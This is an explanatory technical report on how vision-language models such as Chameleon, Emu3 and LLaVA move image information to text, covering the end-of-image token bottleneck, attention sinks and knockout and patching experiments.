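# How Visual Information Reaches Text in Vision-Language Models: Many Image Tokens or a Single End-of-Image Token

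## How an image becomes tokens and by what routes text can read it

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes a picture and some text, usually a question or instruction about the picture, and writes text in reply. The model processes both as a single sequence of tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word. An image token is a position in the sequence that stands for a patch of the picture, or for a code describing a patch, and one picture commonly fills hundreds or thousands of positions. The user's question usually follows the image and takes up perhaps a dozen positions, called question tokens. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last position of the prompt, called the final token.

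Information about the picture has to get from the image positions to the text positions, and models differ in how this happens. In many models the transfer is distributed, meaning that the text draws on a large number of image tokens, none of which is indispensable. Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Gate*, found a single-token bottleneck in Meta's Chameleon and a weaker one in Emu3, from the Chinese research institute BAAI. In these models, most of the image information that the text uses passes through the end-of-image token, a special token meant only to mark where the picture stops. Judging the evidence for this bottleneck requires some knowledge of where image tokens come from and which positions can read which.

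### Two ways of making image tokens

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) describes the most common design, which has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). An adapter converts these vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. A language model already trained on text then processes the converted vectors.

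The encoder has usually been trained on images with captions. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), which introduced the encoder SigLIP, describes the aim as a shared space where a picture's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of unrelated captions. CLIP, an older encoder, was trained with the same aim but a different loss.

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the model LLaVA on CLIP, with a single matrix W as the adapter. If Z is the grid of CLIP features, the image tokens are H = W·Z, each with the same number of dimensions as a word vector. The team first trained W on 595,000 captioned images with the encoder and the language model frozen, so the image tokens had to take a form that the language model could already use. They then trained the language model as well. The loss at both stages counted only the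 words of the answer, so LLaVA never learned to predict image tokens.

More recent models elaborate on this plan. The model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has a SigLIP-2 encoder and a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one image token, and its first training stage again trained only the adapter. The encoder's alignment with text seems to matter a good deal in practice. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the developers tried DINOv3, an encoder that excels at purely visual tasks, and their model learned slowly. They attributed this to the modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text representations occupy inside a model.

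Chameleon and Emu3 make their image tokens differently, with a tokenizer of the type that Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, named VQ-GAN. It contains a codebook, a fixed list of learned vectors z₁, z₂, … z_K. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector ẑ with the number of the nearest codebook entry:

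code = the k that minimizes ‖ẑ − z_k‖

A decoder rebuilds the picture from the codes. Training pushes the rebuilt picture to resemble the original, using a measure of perceptual similarity and another network that learns to tell real patches from rebuilt ones. The codes record what a patch looks like, and because training uses no captions, it doesn't tie them to words.

Once a picture is a string of code numbers, a transformer can learn to predict the next code just as it predicts the next word. According to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), Chameleon's tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 picture into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, and the model's vocabulary of 65,536 entries includes these codes alongside the words. Each codebook entry is a vector of 256 numbers, according to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), but with a shared vocabulary the transformer needs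 only the entry's index, which it uses to look up its own vector. Meta trained Chameleon's transformer from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens of text and images.

*Emu3* (2024) reports that its model uses more tokens for a picture of the same size, 4,096, each drawn from a set of 32,768 codes. The pretraining loss gives image tokens half the weight of text tokens so that image tokens don't dominate. A special token marks the end of every picture, and in part of the training data the caption comes after it, so the model also trains on predicting text from images. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes training the successor model with the same single next-token objective on both images and text.

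Neither Emu3 nor Chameleon was designed to have a bottleneck. Emu3 keeps the architecture of language models such as Llama-2, apart from a larger vocabulary, and Chameleon also largely follows Llama-2, according to *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024).

Serra and colleagues call a model native multimodal if it can output both images and text and its developers trained it from scratch on both, without a pretrained language model or a text-aligned encoder. Such models differ from LLaVA in several ways, and some other models share only some of those differences. VILA-U, for instance, turns text-aligned features into discrete codes and can generate images, but it starts from a pretrained language model. Comparing only Chameleon and LLaVA therefore can't show which difference is responsible for how visual information reaches text.

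### What attention moves

After this point, both kinds of token pass through the same transformer layers. Each position starts with a vector, and every layer adds to it. The running total at a position is its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds back the result of its computation, which stays there unless a later layer removes it.

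A layer has two parts. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and in a standard transformer nothing else does. For every position it computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The product of position i's query with position j's key is a score, and the higher the score, the more of j's value goes into i. For all positions at once:

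output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. A layer runs many of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their results.

M is the causal mask, which adds 0 to the score if j is at or before i and minus infinity if j comes later. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight, and information can move only forward through the sequence.

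This has a consequence that is easy to miss. When the picture comes before the question, the image tokens and the end-of-image token can't take in anything from the question, so their vectors are identical whether the user asks about the dog or about the weather. If one of them is a bottleneck, it has to hold something useful for nearly any question. (With the question first this no longer applies. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA with both orders, at random, for the opening question.)

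### Three routes in a sequence of six tokens

Take a very small prompt: three image tokens I₁, I₂ and I₃, then the end-of-image token E, then two question tokens Q₁ and Q₂. Q₂ is the final token. Every position can read itself. Between different positions the causal mask permits fifteen edges:

| Position | Edges into it |
| --- | --- |
| I₁ | none |
| I₂ | I₁→I₂ |
| I₃ | I₁→I₃, I₂→I₃ |
| E | I₁→E, I₂→E, I₃→E |
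| Q₁ | I₁→Q₁, I₂→Q₁, I₃→Q₁, E→Q₁ |
| Q₂ | I₁→Q₂, I₂→Q₂, I₃→Q₂, E→Q₂, Q₁→Q₂ |

In this report, arrows point in the direction information flows, so I₁→Q₂ means that Q₂ attends to I₁. Serra and colleagues draw their arrows the other way, from the attending position to the attended one. The papers use both conventions.

Suppose I₂ covers a red cup and the question is about its color. In the direct route, the final token takes the color from the image token along the single edge I₂→Q₂ at some layer, say the 20th. In the text-mediated route, the color goes first to a question token (I₂→Q₁ at layer 10, say) and then to the final token (Q₁→Q₂ at layer 20). These two steps need different layers because all positions in a layer compute their attention from the previous layer's output. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially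 this pair of routes as its framework.

Like the text-mediated route, the relay through the end-of-image token takes two steps, I₂→E and then E→Q₂. But E is always the same vocabulary entry, so it starts with the same vector for every picture, and any information it holds about the cup must have arrived through attention. When a model learns to generate images, it uses the vector at I₁ to predict I₂ and the vector at I₂ to predict I₃. E is the first position after the picture from which the model may have to predict a word.

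The color can reach Q₂ by a combination of routes, such as I₂→E→Q₁→Q₂. In that case the question tokens carry visual information, but all of it has come through E, so finding image content in question tokens doesn't rule out a bottleneck upstream of them. Another path is I₂→I₃→Q₂, because the last image token can also read the whole picture. Once the model starts to write, each word of the answer becomes a new position with edges from everything before it, including the image tokens, so the direct route stays available throughout a long answer.

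Some recent designs add channels that the table leaves out. Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which adds more encoder features to the image positions at the first three layers of the language model. In Qwen's version, these features keep the grid and token count of the original ones, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), so the sequence length and the edges stay the same. But swapping the image vectors only at the input leaves the original image's DeepStack features in place.

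Qwen3.5 departs further. According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), its 2B version has only six layers of ordinary attention and 18 of linear attention, in which each token updates a running state and later tokens read that state instead of the earlier positions. *Just MLPs* (2026) treats the two kinds of attention as separate routes for visual information to reach text and blocks each in its own experiment. To block the linear route, it resets the running state to its value before the image. Cutting edges only in the ordinary layers would leave that route open.

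### How narrow one token is

Chameleon-7B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. At any one layer, the 1,024 image tokens hold about 4.2 million numbers and the end-of-image token holds 4,096. Over all 32 layers, the totals are about 134 million and 131,072, so passing the image through the end-of-image token appears to compress it about a thousandfold.

The picture contains far less information than those 4.2 million numbers could hold. It entered the transformer as 1,024 codes, and picking each code from 8,192 options takes 13 bits, so the whole picture amounts to at most 13,312 bits. Everything in the 4.2 million numbers that concerns the picture comes from these bits. The end-of-image token's vector has 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, which gives it room for 65,536 bits, nearly five times as many. Based on storage capacity alone, that one token could hold the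 entire picture.

The usable capacity of a single vector is unknown, but it is almost certainly less than 65,536 bits and presumably far less. Later layers have to extract the information with simple linear operations, and each of Chameleon-7B's 32 attention heads works in a small part of the space (128 numbers, if the heads share the width equally). The vector must also hold whatever else the model keeps at that position. Still, the number of positions is a poor guide to usable capacity. Neighboring image tokens may repeat each other, as in a picture that is mostly sky. The end-of-image token has a somewhat different vector at each of the 32 layers, so more information can pass through it than one vector holds, although these vectors overlap heavily because each is the previous one with something added.

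The task's requirements matter as much. In one test, Serra and colleagues had the models complete the sentence "This animal is a" for pictures from 100 animal classes. Picking one of 100 equally likely classes takes less than 7 bits, so a token could carry enough information for that test with a label and hardly anything else about the picture. Transcribing a photographed page would require far more information.

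### Blocking and replacing

Attention knockout is the standard way to block a route. The experimenter adds minus infinity to the scores of the chosen attention edges before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions. Kaduri et al. and Salazar et al. both define it this way.

Suppose, for example, that Q₂'s scores after exponentiation are 1 for each image token, 6 for E, 1 for Q₁ and 2 for Q₂ itself. The total is 12, so E gets a weight of one half and each image token gets one twelfth. Cutting E→Q₂ lowers the total to 6, which removes E's contribution but also doubles every other weight. Serra and colleagues describe their version of the knockout as setting the attention weights to zero. If the remaining weights are not rescaled afterward, this is a slightly different operation, because those weights then add up to one half.

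In the six-token example, cutting the end-of-image token off from the text removes two edges, E→Q₁ and E→Q₂. Cutting the image tokens off from the text removes six edges, but image information can still reach the text through E. A model with a strict bottleneck at E should fail after the two-edge cut and survive the six-edge cut. A model with distributed transfer should do the reverse. The imbalance is much larger in Chameleon, where each text position receives 1,024 edges from image tokens and one from the end-of-image token.

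However, a knockout that does no harm is hard to interpret. Salazar and colleagues point out that knockout tests whether a model *can* answer without a route, not whether it normally uses that route. If a second route can take over, the model can still answer correctly when its usual route is blocked, which makes the usual route look unused.

Activation patching tests more directly what the model normally uses. The experimenter runs the model on two pictures, for example a cat and a dog, with the same question, and saves the internal vectors from the dog run. The experimenter then runs the model on the cat again, replaces the vector at a chosen position and layer with the corresponding one from the dog run, and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to "dog", the text was getting its information from that position, at that layer or later.

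Salazar and colleagues score the shift on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.02 with the cat picture, 0.92 with the dog picture and 0.47 after the patch. The score is (0.47 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.5, which means the patch moved the probability halfway to its value with the dog picture.

The effect of patching E depends on the layer. Before the first layer, patching has no effect because E's vector is the same for cat and dog. Near the last layer, it also has no effect if the relevant content has already reached the text tokens. In between, the layers where patching changes the output show roughly when E holds the content but the text tokens have not yet received it.

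### What "bottleneck" asserts

Calling a token a bottleneck means claiming four things: that text tokens attend to it, that image content can be read from it, that blocking it destroys performance, and that replacing it changes the model's answer. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

Attention weights show whether text attends to the token. They are easy to collect because the model already computes them, but attention passes on the weight multiplied by the value, so a token with a large weight and a value close to zero contributes almost nothing.

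Serra and colleagues use neighborhood overlap to test whether image content can be read from the token's vectors. They find a picture's nearest neighbors in the model's representation and compute what share are also its neighbors by some reference, such as having the same class label. A high share means that the vector reflects what the picture shows, but not that any later position uses that information. They therefore treat high attention and rich content as signs that a token is a candidate route to the text, and then test it by intervening.

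Knockout tests whether performance depends on the end-of-image token. If performance collapses when the token is blocked, that is strong evidence of dependence, although blocking it also disturbs the other attention weights and removes anything else the token was doing. The test also needs a comparison with blocking all the ordinary image tokens. If that does as much damage, the end-of-image token is important but isn't a bottleneck, because a bottleneck has to carry most of what the text uses.

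Patching tests whether the token's content affects the answer, so of the four kinds of evidence it comes closest to showing that the model uses the token. Each result covers only the information that the question asks about. If a swap changes the answer from "cat" to "dog", it shows that the animal's identity went through the token, but the color of its collar may still reach the text directly from the image tokens.

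## What attention weights and internal representations show

Serra and colleagues started with the two kinds of evidence that require no intervention, attention weights and readable content. For the test with the sentence "This animal is a", they used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each of the 100 animal classes. The text alone doesn't identify the animal, so that information must reach the text positions from elsewhere.

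Besides Chameleon and Emu3, Serra and colleagues ran four models that they class as non-native: LLaVA-OneVision (a later LLaVA with a SigLIP encoder), Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. BAAI published separate versions of Emu3 for generating and understanding images, so Serra and colleagues fine-tuned the image-generating version on captions, questions and instructions until it could do both.

### Measuring attention and content

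The attention score measures how the text divides its attention within the image part of the prompt, which here includes the end-of-image token. For a position j in that part, at one layer:

fⱼ = (1/C) · (1/H) · Σ_heads Σ_i A(i, j)

The inner sum runs over the text positions i after the image, A(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j, H is the number of heads, and C is the constant that makes the scores add up to 1.

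Suppose that in the same six-token prompt, with a single head, Q₁ gives weights of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 to the three image tokens and 0.40 to E, while Q₂ gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 and gives E 0.30. The image tokens and E together receive 1.10, of which E receives 0.70, so E's score is 64%. The score leaves out the attention that the question tokens give to themselves and each other, so it would still be 64% if the image tokens and E received only a fiftieth of the text's attention, divided between them in the same proportions.

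For content, Serra and colleagues use neighborhood overlap:

χ = (1 / nk) · Σ_i |N(i) ∩ N_ref(i)|

Here n is the number of pictures and k is the number of neighbors, set to 30. N(i) is the set of k pictures whose vectors, at the chosen token and layer, are closest to picture i's vector. N_ref(i) is the set of picture i's reference neighbors, here all pictures of the same animal class as picture i.

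Suppose k = 3 and there are four pictures. The jaguar's three nearest neighbors include two jaguars, the flamingo's include three flamingos, the husky's include one husky, and the frog's include no frogs. The overlap is (2 + 3 + 1 + 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. With 100 classes of equal size, random vectors would give an overlap of about 0.01. An overlap of 0.4 with k = 30 means that, on average, 12 of a picture's 30 nearest neighbors show the same kind of animal, about forty times the number expected by chance.

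| Model and token | Share of the text's attention to the image | Overlap with class labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B, end-of-image | 40–50% in layers 2–6, above 15–20% in the second half | above 0.4 |
| Chameleon-7B, last image token | 66–86% in middle and final layers | near 0 |
| Chameleon-7B, 32nd image token | high in layers 5–10 | near 0 |
| Emu3, end-of-image | more than 30–40% after layer 10 | above 0.25 |
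| Emu3, tokens giving the image's size | 10–40% before layer 17 and after layer 30 | near 0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, end-of-image | 10–20% up to layer 13, then under 10% | about 0.2, later below 0.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, ordinary image tokens | nearly all the rest | above 0.4 |

An even split over Chameleon's 1,025 positions would give each about 0.1% of the attention, so the end-of-image token gets 400 to 500 times an even share at its peak. LLaVA's end-of-image token, at a few percent, is probably also well above an even share. However, LLaVA's ordinary image tokens together keep more than 90% of the attention in later layers, and they also hold the class information.

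In Chameleon-7B and Emu3, the overlap at the end-of-image token rises steeply after the first few layers and stays high. Ordinary image tokens in these models start with some class information but lose it past layer 10. The larger Chameleon-34B follows the same pattern, with overlap above 0.4 at the end-of-image token after layer 16 and below 0.25 at every other token.

Class labels test only one property of a picture, so Serra and colleagues repeated the measurement on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. They used a separate text encoder to find pictures with similar captions, which served as the new reference neighbors. The end-of-image token again matched the reference best in Chameleon and Emu3, so in those models it reflects more of a scene than the name of one animal. In the other models, the ordinary image tokens again matched the reference best.

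Part of the contrast follows from the architecture. Attention in LLaVA's vision encoder is bidirectional, so every patch vector can carry information from the whole picture before it reaches the language model. Chameleon uses a causal mask, so the token for the top-left corner of a picture can't contain information about a cheetah further down. The overlap for ordinary image tokens is an average over all their positions. In Chameleon, that average includes many tokens that couldn't have encoded the class, and it could hide a few that do. The last image token is a useful comparison because, like the end-of-image token, it can attend to the entire picture.

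### Attention without content, and content without use

In Chameleon-7B's later layers, the last image token draws up to 86% of the attention to the image, far more than the end-of-image token does at the same depth. But its nearest neighbors reveal almost nothing about the animal, so ranking tokens by attention would misidentify it as the bottleneck. The 32nd image token is a similar case in earlier layers.

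A token with near-zero neighborhood overlap may still contain class information, because the overlap depends on the distance between whole vectors. A few very large coordinates unrelated to the animal can dominate that distance and hide class information in the smaller coordinates, which a later layer could still use. Blocking the 32nd token makes practically no difference, but blocking the last image token lowers Chameleon-7B's captioning scores, although Serra and colleagues describe the effect as not noticeable.

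Janus and Pixtral have the opposite mismatch. Janus's end-of-image token holds a good deal of class information from the earliest layers on, and Pixtral's holds less than Janus's but more than LLaVA's. Neither model depends on the token, since blocking it hardly changes their answers. The token attends to the image like any other position after it, so it can pick up visual content as a by-product. If the text positions can get the same content from hundreds of image tokens, they don't need the copy in the end-of-image token.

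Information in a vector is readable if an analyst can extract it, and the model uses it if changing it would change the output. Neighborhood overlap, probes and decoded words measure only whether information is readable.

### Attention sinks

Chameleon's last image token may be an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention almost regardless of the question. An attention head must distribute its attention even when no token is relevant. In language models, this attention commonly goes to a fixed token near the start of the sequence. That token's value vector is close to zero, so the attention has little effect.

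Visual sinks are image tokens that play a similar role. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, count an image token as a sink if it receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention to the image and lies outside the object the question is about. They tested ten models on questions about small objects in large photographs. They didn't test Chameleon, but its last image token gets well over 600 times an even share.

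Seven of the ten models had strong visual sinks. In the four that use ordinary attention throughout, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's attention output. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's.

Zhang and colleagues also found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the text sink. When they copied the text sink's key onto eight randomly chosen image tokens, those eight received 91% to 97% of the attention to the image. When they removed that direction from the real sinks' keys, the attention mostly returned to the text sink instead of spreading over the picture. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

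In Pixtral, one image token at a fixed place in the grid takes about three quarters of the attention to the image at its peak layer. When Zhang and colleagues removed the token's pull on attention at every layer, Pixtral's accuracy stayed at 50% and nearly all its answers were unchanged, even though its attention chart looks just like that of a single-token bottleneck.

Google's Gemma-4 is the exception. Most of its layers use a sliding window, so each position can attend only to fairly recent positions, and a large image puts the text sink out of reach. Image tokens act as sinks in those layers instead, but their values are of ordinary size, so they dominate the attention output. Without them, the output of the smallest Gemma-4 points in an almost unrelated direction (a cosine of 0.02, compared with at least 0.98 in the four models with ordinary attention). An attention chart alone couldn't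 show that Gemma-4's sinks contribute heavily to the attention output while Pixtral's contribute little.

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, attribute a larger role to visual sinks. They separate sinks that arise inside the language model from sinks that the vision encoder passes on. The encoder's sinks are tokens with unusually long vectors, typically three to five per picture in LLaVA-7B. Averaged over 1,000 questions, each encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention from the answer's tokens and each language-model sink received 1.27%, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. Four encoder sinks together still receive less than 5% of that attention, while some 570 ordinary image tokens receive nearly 90%.

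The encoder's sinks hold a rough summary of what is in the picture but little information about where it is. Luo and colleagues passed image tokens through the language model in isolation and collected the words it predicted from them. For 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the words from sinks matched the main subject far more often than those from ordinary tokens. They also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's vectors. The classifier identified the main object among ten classes in 87% of test pictures when given the average of a picture's sinks, against 51% when given the average of five random ordinary tokens. For the quadrant containing the object, the figures were 31% and 30%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

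When Luo and colleagues gave the language model only the sinks, it did well on questions that call for an overall impression of a simple image. On questions about local details in complex images, it did better without the sinks.

These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues asked about fine details, where a summary of the scene helps little. The sinks they studied also seem to come mostly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the attention to the image in one and 24% in the other. Luo and colleagues' sinks-only test removed every other source of visual information, so it shows that sinks are enough for some questions, but not that the intact model relies on them.

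Serra and colleagues report the attention weights on Chameleon's last image token but not the values those weights multiply, so their results don't show how much the token contributes. Judging by the Pixtral results, most of that 66–86% attention weight could contribute little, but the Gemma-4 results are a reason not to assume so.

### Reading image tokens as words

In models with distributed transfer, the image tokens themselves are the place to look for visual content, and the logit lens is a common way to do it. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final layer's vector by an unembedding matrix W_U, which produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector v from an earlier layer, or from a position where the model would never write anything, such as an image token:

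word = argmax softmax(W_U · v)

Clement Neo and colleagues had already found that in a language model's later layers these words tend to describe the image patch at that position. A picture of a bear at the water's edge might give "fur", "paw", "rock" and "water", each at roughly the position of the patch that shows it.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, used the lens to trace how this content develops inside LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder. For each encoder layer, they stopped the encoder after that layer and sent its output vectors through the adapter and the language model. They then read a word at every image position at the language model's layer 25, where meaningful words were most common.

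The earliest encoder layers gave mostly punctuation and blanks. Across 50 pictures, words for attributes such as color and texture became more frequent from layer 5, peaked around layer 15, then dropped off suddenly as object names replaced them. Li and colleagues also used the word grids to answer questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" by checking whether the object's name or a synonym appeared anywhere in the grid. Accuracy stayed at or below 50%, the level expected from random guessing, until about layer 12.

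This sequence describes the encoder, so it doesn't show when the language model identifies what a patch contains. The early layers may also contain more information than they appear to, because LLaVA's developers trained the adapter only on the encoder's finished output. Li and colleagues reply that the finished output is a sum that includes every earlier layer's contribution, so the adapter was trained on all of them. That partly addresses the problem, but a sum without the later layers' contributions is still unlike anything the adapter received in training. The change from attributes to objects is easier to trust than the exact layer numbers.

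They also used the words to shorten LLaVA's image sequence. A small decoder predicted the word for each image token before the language model ran, and merging consecutive tokens with the same word shortened the sequence by 28% on average. Accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, rose from 60.5% to 61.3%, while accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures, fell from 45.0% to 43.2%. Many of LLaVA's image tokens evidently repeat information from their neighbors.

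Li and colleagues then deleted every token whose word was a punctuation mark, assuming these tokens were meaningless. This brought the total reduction to 58%. Accuracy on GQA was still 60.1%, but on TextVQA it fell to 35.0%. Some of the tokens that seemed meaningless when read with the lens had been helping the model to read text. So a model can also use information that the analyst's tool fails to detect.

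### Dividing LLaVA's information between image and question positions

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure, layer by layer, where LLaVA holds the information that predicts its answer. They used partial information decomposition, which splits what two sources jointly reveal about a target into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

V is the average vector over all image tokens, L is the average over all question tokens, and Y is the answer. R is redundant information, which either source provides alone. U_V is information available only from the image tokens, and U_L is information available only from the question tokens. S is synergy, the information that requires both sources together. For example, if a picture contains a red cup and a blue cup and the user asks for the color of the one on the left, the answer depends on both the picture and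 the question.

Wu and colleagues call U_L "language-unique". The term describes where the information is, regardless of where it came from, so visual information that has moved into the question tokens counts as language-unique.

The study covers six GQA question types, with at least 900 examples of each, and includes only questions the models had answered correctly. At every layer, Wu and colleagues compressed the two averages to fewer dimensions, used a neural network to reshape the data into roughly a bell curve, and computed the information from correlations. They defined R as the smaller of the amounts of information that V and L each contain about Y, and obtained the other parts by subtraction.

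In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-unique information was highest in the first layers and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. At the final layer it averaged about 82% of the total, ranging from 48% to 97% by question type, while vision-unique information made up about 6%. Synergy was also small. The abstract reports it as below 2%, but the paper's final-layer figures work out to about 6% on average and 11% for questions about an object's category. LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses up to four times as many image tokens, produced nearly the same curves.

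Wu and colleagues conclude that the model takes the text-mediated route, in which it translates visual evidence into the question positions and then decides there. To test this, they cut all edges from image tokens to question tokens at all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B, and predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would all rise. All three rose for questions about spatial relations (by 18%, 26% and 9%) and for questions involving logic (by 8%, 10% and 4%). At least one prediction failed for each of the other four question types. For example, synergy and the total both fell for questions about choosing an attribute.

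The unchanged share of language-unique information is a bigger problem for the paper's conclusion. Across the six question types combined, it was 81% of the total both before and after the cut. Removing the image-to-question edges at every layer leaves the question positions almost no way to receive information from the image, so if the 81% had been mainly translated visual evidence, it should have fallen sharply. Much of it presumably reflects what the question alone reveals about the answer (GQA's "choose" questions name the options) or comes from the estimation method.

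There are reasons to suspect the method. The totals run up to 32 bits, enough to single out one answer among four billion, and the answers to these questions need nothing like that. Wu and colleagues themselves advise caution about the absolute values. (Their rule for R also forces either U_V or U_L to be zero in any single calculation, yet both are above zero for five of the six question types, so some further step must lie between the rule and the published figures.)

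Averaging also dilutes information from the image. A cup that covers 5 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens contributes less than 1% of the average image vector, whereas a question has only a few tokens to average. However, Wu and colleagues report the same overall pattern when they use maximum values instead of averages. A method based on correlations can also miss synergy. In the example with the two cups, the answer may correlate with neither source alone, and the method would then find almost no information where the true amount is large. The low synergy could therefore be partly an artifact, and the study adds little to the case for a text-mediated route in LLaVA, even though its curves are compatible with one.

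## Experiments that block the end-of-image token

An analyst can read an animal's class from Chameleon's end-of-image token, but the text might still get the class from somewhere else. To test this, Serra and colleagues blocked the text from attending to that token in every head and layer, and measured how much worse the models did. In a comparison condition, they blocked the text from attending to all the ordinary image tokens instead, and left the end-of-image token readable.

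The experiments use 2,000 random examples from each of three datasets. For VQAv2, the model answers questions about everyday photographs in a word or short phrase. For Flickr30k and MS-COCO, it writes a one-sentence caption. A fourth test reuses the ImageNet animal photographs and the sentence "This animal is a".

The metrics differ between columns. VQAv2 accuracy compares the model's answer with those of ten people and gives full marks if at least three match. CIDEr, the caption metric, measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human captions of the same picture, with more weight on rarer ones. It isn't a percentage, and strong models score above 1. The ImageNet column reports neighborhood overlap with class labels, not accuracy. This overlap is measured at the final token in the last layer, and random vectors would give about 0.01.

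| Model | Text can't read | VQAv2 (accuracy) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | MS-COCO (CIDEr) | ImageNet (overlap) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | – | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | image tokens | 0.40 | 0.13 (from 0.23) | 0.21 (from 0.35) | 0.47 |
| Chameleon-34B | – | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
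| | image tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 (from 0.38) | 0.28 (from 0.42) | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | – | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| | image tokens | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| VILA-U | – | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
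| | end-of-image token | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| | image tokens | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Janus | – | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| | image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Pixtral | – | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | end-of-image token | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | image tokens | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The image-token rows for the two Chameleon models come from an earlier version of the paper. That version's unblocked caption scores for Chameleon were lower, so the table gives them in brackets.

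### Opposite failures in Chameleon and LLaVA

When Chameleon-7B's text tokens can't attend to the end-of-image token, the model's MS-COCO score falls from 0.48 to 0.04 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 0.51 to 0.25. Blocking the same token barely changes LLaVA's results. Its MS-COCO score goes from 0.98 to 0.97, and its VQAv2 accuracy stays at 0.80. Blocking text tokens from attending to the image tokens reduces caption scores to almost zero in LLaVA and the other three models that Serra and colleagues class as non-native.

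In Chameleon, information about the animal's class seems to reach the text almost entirely through the end-of-image token. Chameleon-7B's ImageNet overlap falls to chance when the text can't read that token, but doesn't change when the text can't read any of the 1,024 image tokens. Serra and colleagues also applied each block gradually, starting with the last layers and extending it toward the first, four layers at a time. The overlap fell further as they blocked the end-of-image token in more layers. This suggests that the text picks up the class over a range of layers, because a single reading at one depth would have produced a sudden drop. Blocking the image tokens didn't change the overlap, no matter how many layers the block covered.

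Any knockout also disturbs a model in ways unrelated to lost image content, so Serra and colleagues blocked ten random image tokens as a control. This lowered Chameleon-7B's MS-COCO score from 0.35 to 0.31 and left its VQAv2 accuracy at 0.51 (figures from the earlier version). But ten random tokens usually get very little attention, so blocking them disturbs the model much less than blocking a token that the text attends to heavily.

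Chameleon-7B's last image token is a better control because it receives even more attention than the end-of-image token in the middle and final layers. When it is blocked, the ImageNet overlap stays at 0.46 and the MS-COCO score falls to 0.32, compared with 0.04 when the end-of-image token is blocked. Blocking a heavily attended token is therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

Janus's end-of-image token holds a good deal of class information, but the model seems unable to get much out of it, at least without further training. When this token is the only part of the image available to the text, Janus scores 0.00 on VQAv2 and 0.01 on captions, and the overlap at its final token is 0.06, compared with 0.65 normally.

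### What the comparison condition leaves in place

Chameleon's ImageNet overlap is unchanged in the comparison condition, which means that the text has little need to attend to the image tokens directly. The cut still lets the end-of-image token attend to them (through I₁→E, I₂→E and I₃→E in the six-token example), so the image tokens may still be the source of all the visual information that reaches the text.

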